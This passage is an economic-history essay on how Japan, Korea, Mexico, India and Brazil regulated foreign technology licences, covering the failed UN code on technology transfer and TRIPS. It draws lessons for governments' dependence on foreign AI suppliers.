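Japan began screening earlier and with a narrower aim. The Government of Japan's *Law concerning Foreign Investment* (1950) required approval for any technology contract with payments lasting more than a year. The government had to publish a list of the technologies it wanted. It gave preference to contracts that would most quickly improve the balance of payments, and it could not approve unfair ones. In return, the law provided for payments to foreign suppliers, which mattered when Japan was short of dollars. The law also committed the government to relaxing the controls as the need for them decreased.

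*Foreign Technology Acquisition Policy and Firm Performance in Japan, 1957-1970* (Kiyota and Okazaki, 2005) describes how the screening worked. A firm applied through the Bank of Japan, which passed the file to the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). MITI consulted the bureau responsible for the applicant, the patent agency, a government technical institute and the bureau for the industry that would use the applicant's products, which gave customers an indirect voice. The finance ministry and the central bank then gave their views to a council. Officials who opposed a contract first advised the firm to withdraw it, and formally refused only if the firm insisted.

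In 1961 the Japanese government stopped requiring firms to show that a technology was desirable and began approving licences unless officials found the technology harmful. From 1968 the Bank of Japan approved most contracts unless a minister objected within a month, and it approved those under $50,000 at once. Computers, aircraft, nuclear power and a few other fields stayed under individual review.

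South Korea also used currency and investment rules to screen technology. Valeiras reports that by 1974 the Ministry of Science and Technology was in overall charge of screening, under four laws on foreign capital, foreign exchange, technological development and engineering consultancy. Korea began approving routine contracts automatically in 1978, and in 1984 it replaced approval with a reporting requirement. By then its larger firms had years of experience in choosing and using foreign technology. Japan and Korea loosened their controls as domestic firms grew stronger, whereas the Andean countries did so while struggling to attract capital.

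### What Japan and India asked of IBM

IBM, the American company that dominated the world computer market, tested both the Japanese and the Indian controls because it wanted to own its foreign subsidiaries outright, which both governments disliked.

Japan's exchange rules stopped IBM's subsidiary from sending royalties to its parent company, and IBM sought approval for an agreement that would allow the payments. Japanese computer makers needed IBM's basic patents, which it had refused to license. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Japanese computer manufacturers reach basic patent agreement with IBM* (2020), MITI negotiated between the two sides and in October 1960 accepted IBM's counterproposal in full, while getting IBM to license the patents. By November eight Japanese firms, including NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu and Toshiba, had initialled agreements that let them use IBM's current and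 future patents for five years, in return for royalties of 5 per cent on machines and 1 per cent on components. The government approved IBM's royalty agreement in December.

IBM kept full ownership and its royalties, and earned further fees from its competitors. Japan got legal permission to build computers, but no engineers to explain the patents. The bargain was valuable because at least eight firms were already able to use that permission.

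India's Foreign Exchange Regulation Act of 1973 required companies that were more than 40 per cent foreign-owned to get permission to carry on business. The government generally expected them to reduce foreign ownership to 40 per cent, but allowed a higher share for exporters and certain priority industries. IBM offered to share ownership of part of its Indian business, but the government wanted more, and IBM left in 1978. A state-owned company took over maintenance of the IBM machines in Indian offices, so customers could keep using them. India's computer industry then developed under protection from foreign competition, with mixed results.

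Two things separate the cases. Japan was a larger and faster-growing market, so leaving would have cost IBM more. It also asked IBM for a licence with a price attached, while India asked it to give up control. A supplier has to weigh what a country's terms will cost it everywhere else:

stay if V − T > E

V is the profit the supplier expects in the country, T is the part of that profit it loses under the terms, and E is the cost of other governments demanding the same terms. Licensing patents to Japanese firms cost IBM something, but the firms paid fees. Sharing ownership in India would have invited the same demand from every other country where IBM had a subsidiary, and the Indian market was small. India's demand might have succeeded with a company that already shared ownership elsewhere, because its E would have been lower.

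### Did screening work?

Officials claimed savings. Aguilar listed lower royalties and cheaper goods among the Mexican law's main benefits, but he gave no sum. The revised contracts are better evidence, as are the 52 refusals in his table that involved a total ban on exports, but they do not show what a Mexican firm would have negotiated on its own or how much it later exported. The figures may also understate the problem, because companies had usually adjusted their contracts to the law before filing for registration, and a preliminary sample of the older contracts showed worse violations.

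Saved royalties are a poor measure because a company can make up for them by overcharging for ingredients. Some registries calculated royalties on sales after subtracting imported inputs, to remove an incentive to import more. Suppose a product sells for $100 and contains $30 of ingredients from the parent company. A 5 per cent royalty on the remaining $70 is $3.50. If the parent raises its price for the ingredients to $40, the royalty falls to $3, so the parent loses 50 cents in royalties but gains $10 on the ingredients. The rule therefore barely reduces the incentive to overcharge. Reducing it requires someone to check the price of the ingredients, and Valeiras reports that some countries had linked their registries to customs valuation offices and customs houses for this purpose.

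The best statistical evidence on the effects of the controls comes from Kiyota and Okazaki, who followed companies listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, 349 of them in 1957 and 1,150 by 1970. These companies' licences rose from 136 in 1962 to 291 in 1963, soon after the first relaxation, and from 505 to 686 between 1969 and 1970, after the second. The increases remained after adjusting for differences between firms, so the controls had probably been keeping technology out. In terms of efficiency, they also favoured the wrong firms. Before 1961, past experience with foreign licences helped a firm get another one, but higher productivity did not. After the rules changed, more productive firms without that experience had a better chance of getting licences.

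Firms that obtained licences under the strict regime nevertheless increased their output per worker faster than other firms, mainly because they invested more in machinery. This advantage in output per worker disappeared after 1961. Part of it may have been the profit from holding a licence that competitors could not get, in which case the country gained less than the firms did. Kiyota and Okazaki found no significant effect on total factor productivity, which measures output against labour and capital together. They conclude that the screening avoided serious failure, but they do not recommend it to developing countries.

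It is even harder to say whether screening gave countries older technology. Correa, Beneke and colleagues note in *International Technology Transfer Regimes in Latin America* that governments in the 1970s already worried that licensees were not getting the best technology. A limit on royalties could make this worse. If a supplier would accept 3 per cent for a ten-year-old process but wants 6 per cent for its newest, a 3 per cent limit leaves the buyer with the old one. The registry can report a saving, while the disadvantages of the older process appear only later, in the factory. Kiyota and Okazaki had no data on the quality of the technologies in their sample, so even the Japanese figures cannot show whether screening had this effect.

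Officials also had many contracts to review. The Mexican registry evaluated about 61 a month in its first fourteen months. At that rate, the 4,112 older contracts alone would have taken more than five years, but the law gave companies two years to bring them into line, unless the ministry extended the period. The registry probably became faster with practice, but unanswered applications counted as approved, so a backlog favoured the supplier. Valeiras warned that regulatory systems could break down if governments did not train enough people to process applications properly and in time.

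Screening did not always need a large market and capable local firms to remove bad clauses from licences, though people often say it did. Supplying the same know-how again costs a seller little, so it will often drop an unnecessary restriction to save a modest sale. Mexico got suppliers to do so without Japan's industrial strength. Local capability mattered much more for using the improved terms, because a right to export helps only a firm whose products foreigners want, and a right to do research helps only a firm with researchers. Japan began with a strong base. The Government of Canada (1975), in a study of Japanese technology, reports that by the late 1940s more than 99 per cent of children received compulsory primary schooling and over 40 per cent went on to high school. Market size mattered most when a government wanted something the supplier was determined to keep, such as IBM's patents.

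### What a host state can require of an AI supplier

A registry like Mexico's would miss most AI contracts, because customers accept standard terms on a website and pay by card, often to a company with no office in the country. Providers also change those terms several times a year, so a ministry with ninety days to approve each version would usually be reviewing outdated terms.

One part of the Mexican method does carry over. Mexico put the legal duty on its own firms, which it could reach, and left them to negotiate with the foreign supplier. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, does the same for finance. Banks and insurers that rely on an outside technology provider for a critical or important function must have a contract that gives them and their supervisors rights of access, inspection and audit. The contract must also set notice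 periods and a transition period during which the provider keeps the service running. Mexico's law instead listed prohibited clauses. A bank that uses a foreign model to make loan decisions would need the EU terms if that function is critical or important. The act gives no such general protection to hospitals or city councils.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets cloud customers start moving to a competitor with no more than two months' notice. The provider normally has thirty days to complete the move, or up to seven months if thirty days is technically unworkable. From January 2027, it may not charge for the switch. These rules should cover many AI services sold through the cloud. Customers can take their data with them but not the model, and they may not find an equally good one elsewhere.

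The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers over the developers themselves. Developers of general-purpose models must document their models and explain them to the companies that build on them. Developers of models that pose "systemic" risks must also test for dangers and report serious incidents. A developer outside the EU must generally appoint a representative there. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, require changes to it, and restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

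These powers are useful for safety but do little to reduce dependence. The Commission can remove a model from the market but cannot order a company to offer one, keep its price steady or continue serving Europe. It is similarly limited to a licensing office that could refuse a contract but not write a better one. A severe demand could even drive the supplier out, as happened in India, but with no machines left behind in customers' offices.

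Smaller markets have less room to impose strict requirements on foreign providers. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also makes large foreign providers appoint a local representative, but its maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. Host countries also compete for investment, and Naranjo Vallejo (2025) notes in *Good practices on technology transfer regulations in emerging and developing countries* that an investor choosing between similar countries will probably prefer the one with fewer requirements. Some African states still have 1990s rules modelled on the proposed UN code for technology transfer, while Côte d'Ivoire dropped its local-quota requirements in many sectors in 2018. Competition law could do part of the old registries' work, but Correa and colleagues note that developing countries rarely use it against abuses involving intellectual property.

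Public procurement is probably the most practical instrument for such countries. A ministry needs only one acceptable bidder, and suppliers that refuse its terms can still sell to everyone else in the country. In April 2025 the American government's budget office told federal agencies to guard against lock-in when they buy AI, including by asking for portable data and models and transparent prices. Any government can put similar terms in a tender, and can also require that a model run in a domestic data centre. Open-weight models meet that condition easily, and some suppliers of closed models accept it too. In 2025 Google began offering its Gemini models for customers' own data centres, including ones with no internet connection.

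The supplier of a locally run model may still control the licence and the updates. The model will keep working after a cut-off only if the software can run without connecting to its maker and the ministry's staff can maintain it. A government can write both conditions into the tender, require the supplier to train the staff, and test the system by disconnecting it for a week before paying the final instalment.

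## The failed United Nations code on technology transfer

A country that screens technology licences on its own can lose investors to a neighbour with looser rules. A single code for all countries would have reduced that risk, and developing countries asked the United Nations for one in the early 1970s. Governments negotiated for more than a decade and agreed on most of the text, but never adopted it.

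### Three blocs and six sessions

UNCTAD's governing body, the Trade and Development Board, took up the idea of a code in September 1973, in *Transfer of technology and code of conduct* (1974). The talks soon stalled because developing countries wanted a mandatory code and Western countries wanted a voluntary one or none. In an account published by the STEPS Centre, Geoffrey Oldham recalled that the Pugwash movement, a group of scientists best known for its work on nuclear disarmament, wrote its own draft and sent it to UNCTAD, hoping to break the deadlock. The General Assembly's 1974 programme for a New International Economic Order then gave the project its main political push. After two years of work by government experts, a full conference opened in October 1978.

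Governments negotiated in blocs. The Group of 77 wanted international backing for laws like Mexico's and the Andean Decision 24. Group B, the rich market economies, wanted as little regulation as possible and some assurance about how host governments would treat their companies. Group D, the Soviet Union and its allies, usually sided with the Group of 77. But it also sold technology, and it sometimes sided with Group B, for example in wanting to condemn only "unreasonable" limits on a buyer's research. China put forward its own texts.

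The blocs agreed on a good deal of the code. UNCTAD's *Draft international code of conduct on the transfer of technology* (1985) prints the text as it stood at the end, with the blocs' rival wordings in brackets. The agreed parts recognised a state's right to evaluate and register technology contracts. Suppliers were to guarantee that the technology matched its description, consider requests for training and spare parts, and give buyers separate information on each element of a package where practicable.

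Most of this progress came before 1981. The conference met in 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981, 1983 and 1985. UNCTAD's *Draft international code of conduct on the transfer of technology* (1980) already showed the blocs divided over the title of the chapter on restrictive clauses, and they were still divided over it in the 1983 version and in 1985.

### Binding rules or recommendations

The Group of 77 proposed a preamble that called a legally binding instrument the only effective way to regulate technology transfer, while Group B proposed "guidelines". They disagreed in the same way about companies. The Group of 77 wanted states to *ensure* that their companies *conformed* to the code, while Group B wanted states to *encourage* companies to *follow* it.

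In 1985 the president of the conference suggested a compromise: governments would adopt "universally acceptable recommendations" and meet again five years later to reconsider their legal status. The Group of 77 could probably have accepted this. Joel Davidow, an American lawyer whom UNCTAD consulted in 1987, thought the choice between "shall" and "should" was no longer crucial.

Even a binding code would have had no court. The blocs had agreed that the committee overseeing it could not act "like a tribunal" or judge the conduct of any government or company in a particular deal. National authorities, which could already enforce their own laws, would have had to enforce the code.

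### Harm to competition or harm to development

The fourth chapter listed fourteen practices to avoid, including bans on research, tied purchases, export restrictions and clauses requiring the buyer to hand over its improvements. The Group of 77 and the socialist states wanted to add five more, among them limits on production volume and overly long contracts, and the Group of 77 alone wanted a sixth. The main dispute was over the paragraph introducing the list, because it would determine when a listed practice was acceptable.

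Group B wanted a competition test, under which a clause is objectionable if it restricts competition more than the seller needs to protect its intellectual property and significantly weakens competition in the market concerned. The Group of 77 wanted a development test, under which a clause would also be objectionable if it hindered the economic and technological development of the buyer's country. The three hypothetical cases below show where the tests agree and where they differ.

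| Clause | Competition test | Development test |
|---|---|---|
| The dominant maker of a drug requires a licensee to give it every improvement, for nothing | Avoid | Avoid |
| One of six rival makers of a pump bans a small Peruvian licensee from exporting | Probably acceptable, since foreign buyers have five other suppliers | Avoid, if it stops Peruvian firms from learning to export |
| A parent company tells its subsidiary which countries to supply | Usually outside the test, since the two do not compete | Depends on the host country's laws and plans |

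The competition test had decades of court decisions behind it, while the development test had none. Carlos Correa, an Argentine official who also advised UNCTAD, conceded that the content of the development test depended on each country's philosophy of development. But that test did address the complaint that had started the negotiations. Developing countries regulated licences to correct unequal bargaining, and unequal bargaining can produce an export ban that does no measurable harm to competition.

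The two tests also had shared origins. According to Davidow, most of the practices in the early drafts came from the regulations of Mexico and Brazil, which had borrowed from American and European competition law. Correa and Davidow's notes appear in UNCTAD's *Draft International Code of Conduct on the Transfer of Technology* (1988), together with a joint report by the experts, who thought many of the same clauses would fail both tests.

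The Group of 77 made its own task harder by insisting that the code apply to every country. Correa pointed out that a universal development test would have governed even a licence between a German company and an American one, and Western governments had no such concept in their own law. A code limited to sales to developing countries would have avoided this problem, but Western governments would have had even less to gain from signing it.

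### Parents, subsidiaries and the last nights

The talks finally broke down over whether the fourteen practices should apply between a parent company and its subsidiary. Group B wanted to treat such dealings as acceptable unless the company was abusing a dominant market position. For developing countries, this would have left out much of the problem, since foreign companies took most of their returns through their subsidiaries, as the Colombian drug industry had shown.

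Raghavan (1985), a news report from Geneva in *United Nations*, describes the end of the talks. Negotiators worked through the night of Thursday 30 May and came up with a compromise under which they would not consider the practices "inappropriate" between related companies if the companies complied with the national laws and declared development policies of the buyer's country. By Friday night it was clear that some Western governments would not accept this, and the negotiators gave up at four on Saturday morning. Sources in the Group of 77 named the Netherlands, Britain and the United States as the hard-liners. That is one side's account, but the official draft shows the disputed words in brackets.

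Western governments reasonably objected to "declared development policies", because a policy is not a law. Suppose a Dutch parent tells its Peruvian subsidiary not to sell in Chile, where the parent has another factory. If Peru has no law against this but its five-year plan calls for more exports, the compromise would have put the Dutch company in breach of the code. Davidow argued that rules on what a company may tell a firm it owns amount to regulation of investment, and that the only standard available for such regulation is each country's national interest.

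That argument does not explain why, according to Raghavan's sources, the hard-liners also rejected variants that mentioned only national law, since a subsidiary has to obey its host country's law anyway. They may have feared that the wording would endorse host laws they were contesting elsewhere. Their refusal did not reduce developing countries' legal power, because the draft left national law intact, but it denied those countries international approval for using that power.

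### Whose law governs the contract

At first the developing countries wanted the law of the buyer's country to govern every technology contract, and its courts to settle disputes. Group B wanted the two companies to choose both the law and the forum. Under Group B's proposal, a Kenyan firm and a German supplier could choose Swiss law for their whole contract, and a Kenyan rule against export bans might then never apply to it.

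The president's 1985 text let the parties choose the law but preserved any national rules that a contract cannot override. The Kenyan rule would therefore still apply to a contract under Swiss law if Kenya had made the rule mandatory. Both sides had moved towards this position by then, although the Group of 77 still wanted the buyer's country to be able to forbid the choice. UNCTAD's experts thought the president's version was ready for adoption.

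### The competition test returns through trade law

The experts met in August 1987 and recommended the competition test, reasoning that each country could still apply a development test at home. Correa urged developing countries to accept the draft as it stood. He warned that if the talks lapsed, the subject would move to trade negotiations, where these countries would get worse terms.

In April 1994 governments signed the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), part of the treaties that created the World Trade Organization (WTO). It requires members to protect patents and other intellectual property rights. Article 40 allows, but does not require, members to act against licensing practices that abuse those rights and harm competition. It gives three examples: giving the seller exclusive rights to the buyer's improvements, barring the buyer from challenging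 a patent, and forcing the buyer to license rights as a package.

In September 1995 the head of UNCTAD recommended that governments formally suspend the talks on the code. His report, UNCTAD's *Negotiations on an International Code of Conduct on the Transfer of Technology* (1995), concluded that TRIPS had resolved the old dispute in favour of the competition test. This is a fair reading of Article 40 but perhaps too strong for the whole agreement. Article 8, which UNCTAD's *Transfer of Technology* (2001) reproduces, also permits measures against practices that "adversely affect the international transfer of technology", as long as they are consistent with the rest of the agreement. A government could still cite those words to defend a rule based on development.

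Poor countries got one positive promise. Under Article 66.2 of the TRIPS agreement, developed members "shall provide incentives" to their own companies and institutions to encourage technology transfer to the least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest states. The duty is binding, but it only requires incentives, so a rich state can fulfil it with a modest grant scheme even if no technology moves. Countries such as India, Brazil and Peru do not qualify.

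Since 2003 rich WTO members have had to report each year on what they do under Article 66.2 of TRIPS. Suerie Moon (2008), in *Does TRIPS Art. 66.2 Encourage Technology Transfer to LDCs?*, examined the reports from 1999 to 2007 and found that only 22 per cent of the listed programmes involved technology transfer aimed at the least developed countries. Many programmes served developing countries in general, and others did not transfer technology at all. Members had never agreed on what "technology transfer" meant, so they could report almost any aid project. No least developed country has brought a WTO case over the article, and such a case would be hard to win without a definition or a minimum amount.

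### Why the code failed

Correa blamed the deadlock on the economic reversal of the 1980s. During the oil boom, developing countries could demand a new economic order, but by 1987 they were short of money and wanted foreign investment. This explains why the deadlock lasted but not how it began, since the main disputes were already visible in May 1980, two years before Mexico's debt crisis.

Divisions among the buyers probably weakened the Group of 77 without splitting it. The group put forward common texts to the end, and only China stood apart. But many members were relaxing controls at home while defending them in Geneva. The Andean countries loosened Decision 24 in 1987, and Western negotiators had little reason to make concessions over laws that were already disappearing.

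The buyers also had nothing to withhold as leverage. Their best argument was that, without a code, companies would face conflicting national laws. One participant told Raghavan that companies might some day want a code for that reason, "but that time is not yet". That time never came, because the debt crisis made governments repeal the laws that would have conflicted.

In another UN negotiation, governments agreed in 1980 on a set of principles against restrictive business practices, after little more than a year of talks. Sauvant (2015), in *The Negotiations of the United Nations Code of Conduct on Transnational Corporations*, explains that both sides gained something. Developing countries got principles against abuses by multinational companies, and rich countries saw a way to open up state monopolies and spread their own idea of competition policy. The principles were voluntary, and they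 rested on the competition approach, which was a concession the Group of 77 refused to make in the technology code.

TRIPS went further, backed by trade sanctions and by concessions in other areas, such as an end to rich countries' quotas on textiles. The code on technology transfer offered sellers little beyond predictability, which they valued less than the freedom to write their own contracts. Buyers had secured a more definite exchange in the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but they did so by agreeing to forgo nuclear weapons.

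A voluntary code might still have grown stronger with time. *Looking Back, Looking Ahead* (2016), the Institute for Human Rights and Business's adaptation of Sauvant's conclusions, cites the 1976 guidelines for multinational companies from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The guidelines became more effective because trade unions, and later campaign groups, could bring cases to the bodies that oversee them. The technology code's committee was to stay out of disputes between the parties to a deal, so the code could hardly have developed in this way.

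Several developing countries drew on the unfinished draft for their own laws, including the African rules of the 1990s, and companies reported using it as a reference when they negotiated contracts. It is hard to say how much the draft added, because it had taken many of its practices from Mexico and Brazil and so mostly spread existing rules to countries that had not yet written any.

### What governments have promised on access to AI

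The UNCTAD code would not have covered most AI contracts even if governments had adopted it. It covered the transfer of "systematic knowledge" for making a product, applying a process or rendering a service. A ministry that pays for answers from a model on someone else's computers receives a service but not the knowledge behind it. A licence to run and adapt a model locally would more likely have been covered.

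The competition test would also do little against the clause that forbids customers from training competing models, because one customer's compliance hardly affects competition among several large developers. Under the development test, a government could object that the clause prevents its own firms from learning to build models, which is closer to what worries middle powers.

Recent promises on AI do not cover contracts. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution that calls on states to help developing countries gain access to AI. In July it adopted a Chinese one on capacity building, meaning help with skills, institutions and infrastructure. Both passed without a vote, and neither is binding. In August 2025 the Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual intergovernmental dialogue, which give poorer countries a chance to be heard but no right to chips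 or models. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has since asked for a $3 billion fund, financed by voluntary contributions, to build basic AI capacity in developing countries.

About ninety countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration of the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration refers to a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which promotes access to basic AI resources and describes itself as voluntary and non-binding. The head of the American delegation told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, so the American endorsement suggests that the text demanded little. Leading developers separately committed in New Delhi to publish aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages, but they did not promise to keep serving any country.

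China has made more specific offers of training. In its capacity-building plan of September 2024, it promised ten courses for developing countries by the end of 2025, a small commitment that outsiders can check. In its action plan of July 2025, it asked all countries to cooperate on infrastructure, open-source models and help for the global South. At the same time, it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai. The action plan does not specify any amount of computing power or require Chinese companies to keep publishing their models.

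### A recent test: the Pandemic Agreement

The Pandemic Agreement shows what supplier countries will accept in a treaty when the case for sharing is unusually strong. World Health Organization (WHO) members adopted it in May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The United States was leaving the organisation and did not take part.

Article 11 of the WHO Pandemic Agreement requires each party to promote the transfer of technology for making vaccines and other pandemic products, but only "as mutually agreed". Rich countries with large drug industries had insisted on such wording, and a footnote defines it as "willingly undertaken". A company can therefore refuse to share a process, and its government still meets its obligation if it encourages sharing in some other way. The 1985 draft of the UN code also used the phrase "mutually agreed", so supplier countries' position on this point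 had not changed in four decades, even after a pandemic.

Article 12 sets firmer numbers. Drug makers that join a system for sharing dangerous pathogens would sign binding contracts with the WHO. In a pandemic emergency they would aim to make 20 per cent of their output available to the WHO as they produced it, donating at least half of that and normally reserving the rest at affordable prices. In return they would receive samples and genetic data that countries had collected. Companies will have less reason to sign if they can get the same data from open databases. Governments left such details to an annex, and agreed not to open the treaty for signature until they had adopted the annex.

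| Text | Who has to act | What they have to do | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPS, Article 66.2 | Rich WTO members | Give their own firms incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries, and report | A WTO case is possible, but nobody has brought one |
| Pandemic Agreement, Article 11 | Every party | Promote transfers that the owner willingly makes | No penalty |
| Pandemic Agreement, Article 12 | Drug makers that sign contracts | Set aside a share of output in an emergency | Breach of contract |
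| UN resolutions on AI, 2024 | Nobody | States may offer help | Nothing |
| New Delhi declaration and charter, 2026 | Nobody | Signatories may promote access | Nothing |
| China's AI plans, 2024 and 2025 | China, by its own promise | Run ten training courses | Loss of credibility |

Article 12 is the only one of these provisions that specifies how much suppliers must hand over, and the only one that gives them something they need in return. However, it provides finished doses rather than the ability to make them. The closest equivalent in AI would be a guaranteed share of computing time or model access during a shortage, which would help a country through an emergency but leave it just as dependent on suppliers afterwards.

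## Reserving the home market for domestic producers

Screening laws and codes of conduct are meant to get better terms from foreign suppliers. Import substitution instead reserves the home market for domestic firms while they learn to make the product, so that the country can do without those suppliers. Buyers face higher prices or worse products in the meantime, and the usual justification for this is the infant-industry argument.

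### The Mill–Bastable test

A new factory often has higher costs than its foreign rivals because it has had less practice. Protecting it is justified only if it also creates some benefit that it cannot keep for itself, such as the skills of engineers who later leave to work for competitors. Otherwise, a firm that expects to become profitable can borrow to cover its early losses. John Stuart Mill, the best-known early defender of protecting new industries among free-trade economists, argued that protection must be temporary and that the industry must eventually survive without it. Charles Bastable, a later economist, added that the eventual gains must exceed the costs, counting distant gains for less than immediate ones. Economists call these two conditions the Mill–Bastable test.

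If a country buys q units a year, p is the foreign price in year t, c is the domestic cost in that year and r is the discount rate, protection pays when this sum is positive:

V = Σ q × (p − c) ÷ (1 + r)^(t − 1)

Suppose a country buys 100,000 machines a year. Foreign ones cost $1,000 and stay at that price. Domestic ones cost $1,500 in the first year, $100 less each year after that, and $900 from the seventh year on. If the country buys only domestic machines, it overpays by $50 million in the first year and by a total of $150 million over the first five years. From the seventh year on, it saves $10 million a year.

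| | 5% discount rate | 10% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of protection | $141 million | $133 million |
| Later gains | $157 million | $62 million |
| Result | Gain of $16 million | Loss of $71 million |

The industry meets Mill's condition in both columns because its products end up cheaper than its rivals', but it meets Bastable's only in the first. The second column is probably the relevant one for a country that is short of capital, as most countries with infant industries are.

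The example also assumes that foreign costs stay constant. Suppose instead that they fall by a fixed percentage every year, and that the domestic industry again starts 50 per cent more expensive.

| Yearly fall in domestic cost | Yearly fall in foreign cost | Years until the domestic product is as cheap |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 1.4 |
| 25% | 20% | 6.3 |
| 22% | 20% | 16 |
| 20% | 20% | Never |

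In the last row, the domestic industry makes impressive progress, halving its costs in about three years, but its customers permanently pay 50 per cent too much. This is roughly what happened to Brazil's computer industry.

### How Brazil reserved its computer market

In the early 1970s Brazil relied on foreign companies, above all IBM, for its computers. Marques (1999), in *Reserva de Mercado* ("market reserve"), describes how three groups came to want a domestic industry. Engineering professors wanted their graduates to have jobs designing things. Military engineers had to call in foreign technicians for the computers on frigates the navy had bought from Britain. Managers of state data-processing companies wanted equipment that suited their work, such as a cheap system for typing in tax returns.

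University teams had already worked out how imported terminals and modems functioned and had designed their own, but private investors saw no point in building factories to compete with IBM. In 1977 CAPRE, the Brazilian agency responsible for government computing, therefore held a competition for the right to make minicomputers, which were smaller and cheaper than the mainframes that large organisations used. It chose three Brazilian firms to join the state-owned Cobra and shut out other companies, though IBM kept the mainframe market. The winners could start from a foreign licence but had to hire Brazilian teams to design later models. According to *Computer Bargaining in México and Brazil 1970-1990* (Beck, 2012), the policy allowed a firm to buy a foreign technology only once, so that it could not rely on repeated licences.

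Marques considers this first phase a success, because within about five years the firms were selling models of their own design and no longer needed their licensors. But Beck points out that Brazilian firms bought foreign licences again in 1984, when their engineers needed help with the next generation of more powerful minicomputers. Those designs had been on sale abroad for two to five years by the time they reached Brazil.

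Officers from the military government's intelligence service took over computer policy around 1980 through a new agency, SEI, and when personal computers arrived, they applied the minicomputer rules to them. Marques blames the later failure on this decision. A minicomputer cost tens of thousands of dollars, and specialists negotiated each sale. Personal computers were standardised and sold to millions of people, so small differences in cost mattered far more. In his view, the government should therefore have reconsidered which parts to make at home and which to import. This part of his account is convincing. He also argues that the officers made this mistake because they had intimidated the profession that had publicly debated the first reserve. That is harder to judge, because the engineers who would have debated the second reserve depended on it for their careers.

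In October 1984 Congress turned the policy into law, giving SEI control of computer imports until October 1992. The law covered anything that used digital technology, including chips and software. A company counted as Brazilian only if Brazilian residents held all its voting shares and at least 70 per cent of its total shares. Brazilian firms could deduct up to twice their research spending from their taxable profits.

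By Beck's figures, the number of Brazilian companies registered in the industry grew from four in 1977 to 310 in 1986. In 1986 they spent $154 million on research and development, about half a million dollars each, while IBM spent more than thirty times their combined total. The reserve was meant to give Brazilian firms enough customers to become efficient, but it divided those customers among hundreds of small producers.

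### What computer buyers paid

Comparing computer prices across countries and years is difficult because the machines keep changing. Luzio and Greenstein (1993), in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*, used what economists call a hedonic method. They collected about 2,500 prices for 513 Brazilian models from lists that the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* printed between October 1984 and July 1992. From these they estimated how much each feature, such as memory, disk space or a faster processor, added to the price:

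ln(price) = constant + effects of features + effect of the model's age + effect of the date

The date effect shows how the price of an unchanging machine moved over time. The results were then compared with those of an American study that used the same method.

Brazilian computers improved quickly, at close to the international rate, but never caught up. In 1984 they cost 87 per cent more than equivalent American computers. Brazil's ratio of price to performance in 1985 matched that of the United States in the middle of 1981, and by 1990 the lag was more than five years.

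The size of the price gap after 1984 is less certain. Luzio and Greenstein put it at 70 to 100 per cent in their summary, but their own yearly figures imply that it had shrunk to 27 per cent by 1988. Those yearly figures are shaky because they convert prices at the official exchange rate, which the government froze for part of 1986 and again in early 1989. Beck, using a consultancy's figures for complete systems with printers, reports a much larger gap in 1987, when a basic IBM-compatible computer cost $5,850 on average in Brazil and $1,850 in the United States. A smuggler would supply one for $2,460.

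To estimate the buyers' loss, Luzio and Greenstein asked how much better off buyers would have been if they could have paid American prices. If k is the fraction by which opening the market would have cut the price, S is what buyers spent and e measures how strongly demand responds to price, their calculation amounts to

loss = k × S × (1 + e × k ÷ 2)

The last bracket accounts for people who would have bought a computer at the lower price. In 1984 k was 0.466, legal sales were $126.5 million and e was 1.5, which gives a loss of about $80 million. Over the five years to 1988 the loss was $716 million, or a third of what buyers spent. The journal version of the study, Luzio and Greenstein (1995), lowered that share to almost 20 per cent.

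Part of the buyers' loss became profit for Brazilian manufacturers, so it was not a loss to the country. The economists could not measure how much, but if it was half, the later estimate implies a net cost of roughly 10 per cent of spending. They consider their figures conservative because the figures leave out the harm to other industries that needed good computers. But they also assume that Brazilians would have paid American prices in an open market, which could make the figures too high. Beck reports that imported computers remained fairly expensive after the market opened, as much because of foreign companies' pricing as because of the remaining tariffs.

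Many buyers got around the reserve by buying smuggled machines, which Beck reports made up about a quarter of the personal computers in use in 1987 and at least half by the early 1990s. Large companies and government offices were easier to raid, so they bore most of the reserve's cost. Carmakers successfully resisted a plan to extend the reserve to the electronics in cars, arguing that it would damage their exports. São Paulo's industrial federation told the government in 1987 that import delays were a great obstacle to Brazilian industry. The reserve thus turned some domestic firms against others, as protection often does when it covers goods that other producers use.

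### American pressure and the end of the reserve

In September 1985 the American government opened a case against Brazil under Section 301 of its trade law, which allows retaliation against unfair foreign practices. The companies it was acting for were unenthusiastic. IBM had a profitable mainframe business in Brazil and, as Beck explains, did not want it disrupted. No American firm answered the government's request for written submissions. IBM and Hewlett-Packard nevertheless won approval for projects in Brazil during the talks, because Brazilian officials now found it harder to refuse them.

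The dispute became serious in 1987, when SEI refused to let Microsoft license its MS-DOS operating system in Brazil. A Brazilian company, Scopus, had made a "functional equivalent" and later admitted that parts of it were copied from MS-DOS. On 13 November President Reagan announced that he would raise tariffs on Brazilian goods to offset $105 million in lost American sales. His statement (Reagan Library, 1987) also proposed banning imports of the computer products that Brazil protected. The ban would have cost Brazil little, since its firms exported almost no computers. The tariff list was more threatening because it included shoes, steel, aircraft and orange juice. A memo that the CIA has since declassified cites a much higher estimate of lost sales, $337 million to $452 million a year.

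Brazil passed a law protecting software copyright and allowed the newest version of MS-DOS, and Washington suspended its plans in February 1988. The reserve survived, and American pressure may even have prolonged it, because no Brazilian president could be seen to abandon it under threat. It ended because Brazilian buyers and voters had turned against it. Fernando Collor won the presidency promising free-market reform, took office in 1990 and began dismantling the controls. Brazil's Congress passed a replacement law in 1991, which took effect when the old one expired in October 1992. Tariffs on finished computers fell to only 40 per cent at first, and then to 35.

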